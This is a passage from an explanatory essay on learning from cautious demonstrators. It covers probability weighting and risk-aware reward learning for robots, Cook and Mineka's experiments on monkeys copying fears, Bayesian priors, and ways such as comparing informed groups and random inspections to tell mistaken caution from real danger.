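A learner that assumes people are risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about average outcomes, will misread this kind of caution as a stronger dislike of harm. One version of prospect theory replaces a probability p with the weight

w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^γ)

With γ = 0.5, a person treats a 1% chance as about 12% and a 10% chance as about 22%. Someone who would walk 100 steps to avoid a certain fall would walk 12 steps to avoid a 1% chance of one. A risk-neutral learner that knew the true chance would conclude that a fall was as bad as walking about 1,200 steps. To avoid a floor with a 10% chance of a fall, it would send a robot on a detour of up to 120 steps, while the person would walk only 22.

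Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, tested this kind of error in a simulation of a robot moving among pedestrians. Simulated teachers compared pairs of actions, and the learners inferred rewards from these comparisons. When the teachers gave extra weight to rare dangers, a learner that allowed for this chose much better actions than a risk-neutral one. When the teachers were risk-neutral, the risk-neutral learner did better because it had less to estimate. They have not yet tried the method with human teachers.

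The same problem arises with recorded demonstrations. In *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the demonstrators were programs trained to avoid the worst outcomes of simulated robot tasks. Methods that assumed risk-neutral demonstrators did poorly, while a program that only copied the demonstrators' actions did moderately well.

### Fears that monkeys copy

A learner can also protect itself from mistaken demonstrators by being harder to convince about some dangers than others. Cook and Mineka (1989), in *Observational Conditioning of Fear to Fear-Relevant Versus Fear-Irrelevant Stimuli in Rhesus Monkeys*, found that monkeys do something like this.

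Researchers filmed two monkeys reacting with terror to a live snake and a large toy one. They edited the tapes so that the monkeys seemed to be reacting either to smaller toy snakes or to artificial flowers. Twenty-two laboratory-reared monkeys with no experience of snakes each watched one of the two versions over 12 sessions. Afterwards, each monkey had to reach over the toy snakes or the flowers to get food.

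The monkeys that had watched the snake tapes hesitated and showed distress. Those that had watched the flower tapes reached over flowers about as readily as over wooden blocks, although they had seen exactly the same frightened behaviour. In a second experiment, 20 monkeys saw the same kind of film with a toy crocodile and a toy rabbit, and learned to fear only the crocodile.

In a related experiment, monkeys learned about flowers roughly as fast as about toy snakes when either one signalled a reward, so the flowers were not simply harder to notice. Cook and Mineka suggest that evolution prepared monkeys to learn some fears more easily than others, though they had little direct evidence that crocodiles had preyed on rhesus monkeys. Other research has given this theory mixed support, according to *Conditional stimulus choices affect fear learning*.

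Bayes' rule can produce a similar pattern, whether or not monkeys reason this way. Suppose a demonstrator shows fear of 80% of dangerous objects and 20% of harmless ones. If the learner starts with a 30% chance that a snake-like object is dangerous, one frightened demonstrator raises it to 63%. If the learner starts at 0.1% for a flower, the same demonstrator raises it to only 0.4%. The learner would need to see five independent demonstrators frightened of the flower to put the chance above 50%.

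Over the 12 sessions, each monkey saw 144 scenes of fear, but only two demonstrators appeared in them. One of the two had learned to fear snakes by watching another monkey, so her fear was not independent evidence that snakes were dangerous.

A low prior for flowers protects the learner from baseless fears, but it would also make the learner reject a true warning about a poisonous flower. New hazards are especially likely to cause this error. Cook and Mineka note that people seldom develop phobias of electrical outlets, although outlets may be at least as likely as snakes to be part of a frightening experience. If an engineer gave a robot a prior of zero for some kind of object, no number of warnings could change its estimate. A small nonzero prior would allow independent warnings to add up.

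The monkeys' filter also let through a false alarm, since the snakes they learned to fear were made of rubber. The monkeys copied the fear easily because the toys looked like a real danger.

Seeing a calm demonstrator first can also reduce how much fear observers learn from a frightened one. *How observing others influences the subsequent acquisition of fear of bodily sensations* describes an experiment by Mineka and Cook in which monkeys that had first watched a calm monkey with snakes later learned less fear, or none, from a frightened one. In the example above, a calm demonstrator would divide the odds of danger by four, and a frightened one would then only return them to their starting value. This is useful if the calm monkey knows that the snake is harmless, but if it does not recognise a real danger, its calmness can stop others from learning a fear they need.

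### Telling mistaken caution from real danger

To tell Ana, Ben and Cara apart, an experimenter could begin with a different floor, where everyone knows the chance of a fall is 10%. If crossing still saves four steps, Ana should cross, since her expected loss is only one step. Ben's is 10 steps and Cara's is 100, so they should go round. The experimenter could then return to the original floor and tell all three that the true chance of a fall there is 0.9%. Ben should now cross, because his expected loss is only 0.9 steps, but Cara should still go round.

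This test works only if people believe what the experimenter tells them and can act on it. Ohman and Mineka (2001), in *Fears, Phobias, and Preparedness*, propose that an evolved fear system responds automatically to some threats and is "relatively impenetrable to cognitive control". Someone with a phobia might therefore avoid a snake even after accepting that it is harmless. If people do start crossing the floor, this shows that their caution depended on a belief, but not that the new belief is correct, because they might also have crossed if the experimenter had lied.

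Comparing people who have different information doesn't require persuading anyone. Suppose a building's maintenance staff have seen the beams under a floor and visitors have not. If the staff walk across the floor while the visitors go round, the visitors are probably mistaken about the danger. If the staff go round and the visitors walk across, the staff probably know of a weakness. The comparison is less reliable if the staff are lighter, more hurried or more used to taking risks than the visitors. If both groups go round, the floor may be weak, or both may have heard the same rumour.

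*Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity* (2026) proves that an observer can sometimes work out unseen actions and their effects from records of several demonstrators who behave differently in the same surroundings. Records from a single demonstrator are generally not enough. The proof does not cover hidden beliefs, but it suggests why a varied group could be more informative than a large group of similar people.

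Surveyors near minefields ask cautious people for their reasons to find out whether, for example, ten neighbours all heard the same story. But people cannot always explain their caution, and mountain guides often struggle to. Choices between gambles can help measure people's attitudes to risk without needing explanations. In a simulation in *A Noise-Robust Elicit-to-Optimize Framework for Distortion Riskmetrics via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent chose its preferred option only 60% of the time, yet a program could tentatively identify its attitude to risk after about 100 choices. Real people might lose patience before then, or answer differently when the danger is physical.

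The most direct check is to test some of the places. If inspectors pick 50 avoided floors at random and find 10 weak ones, probably between 10% and 34% of all avoided floors are weak. The inspectors should also test floors that people use freely, because testing only the avoided ones would never reveal a hazard that nobody had noticed. If they test 50 of these and find no weak ones, as many as 6% of all freely used floors could still be weak.
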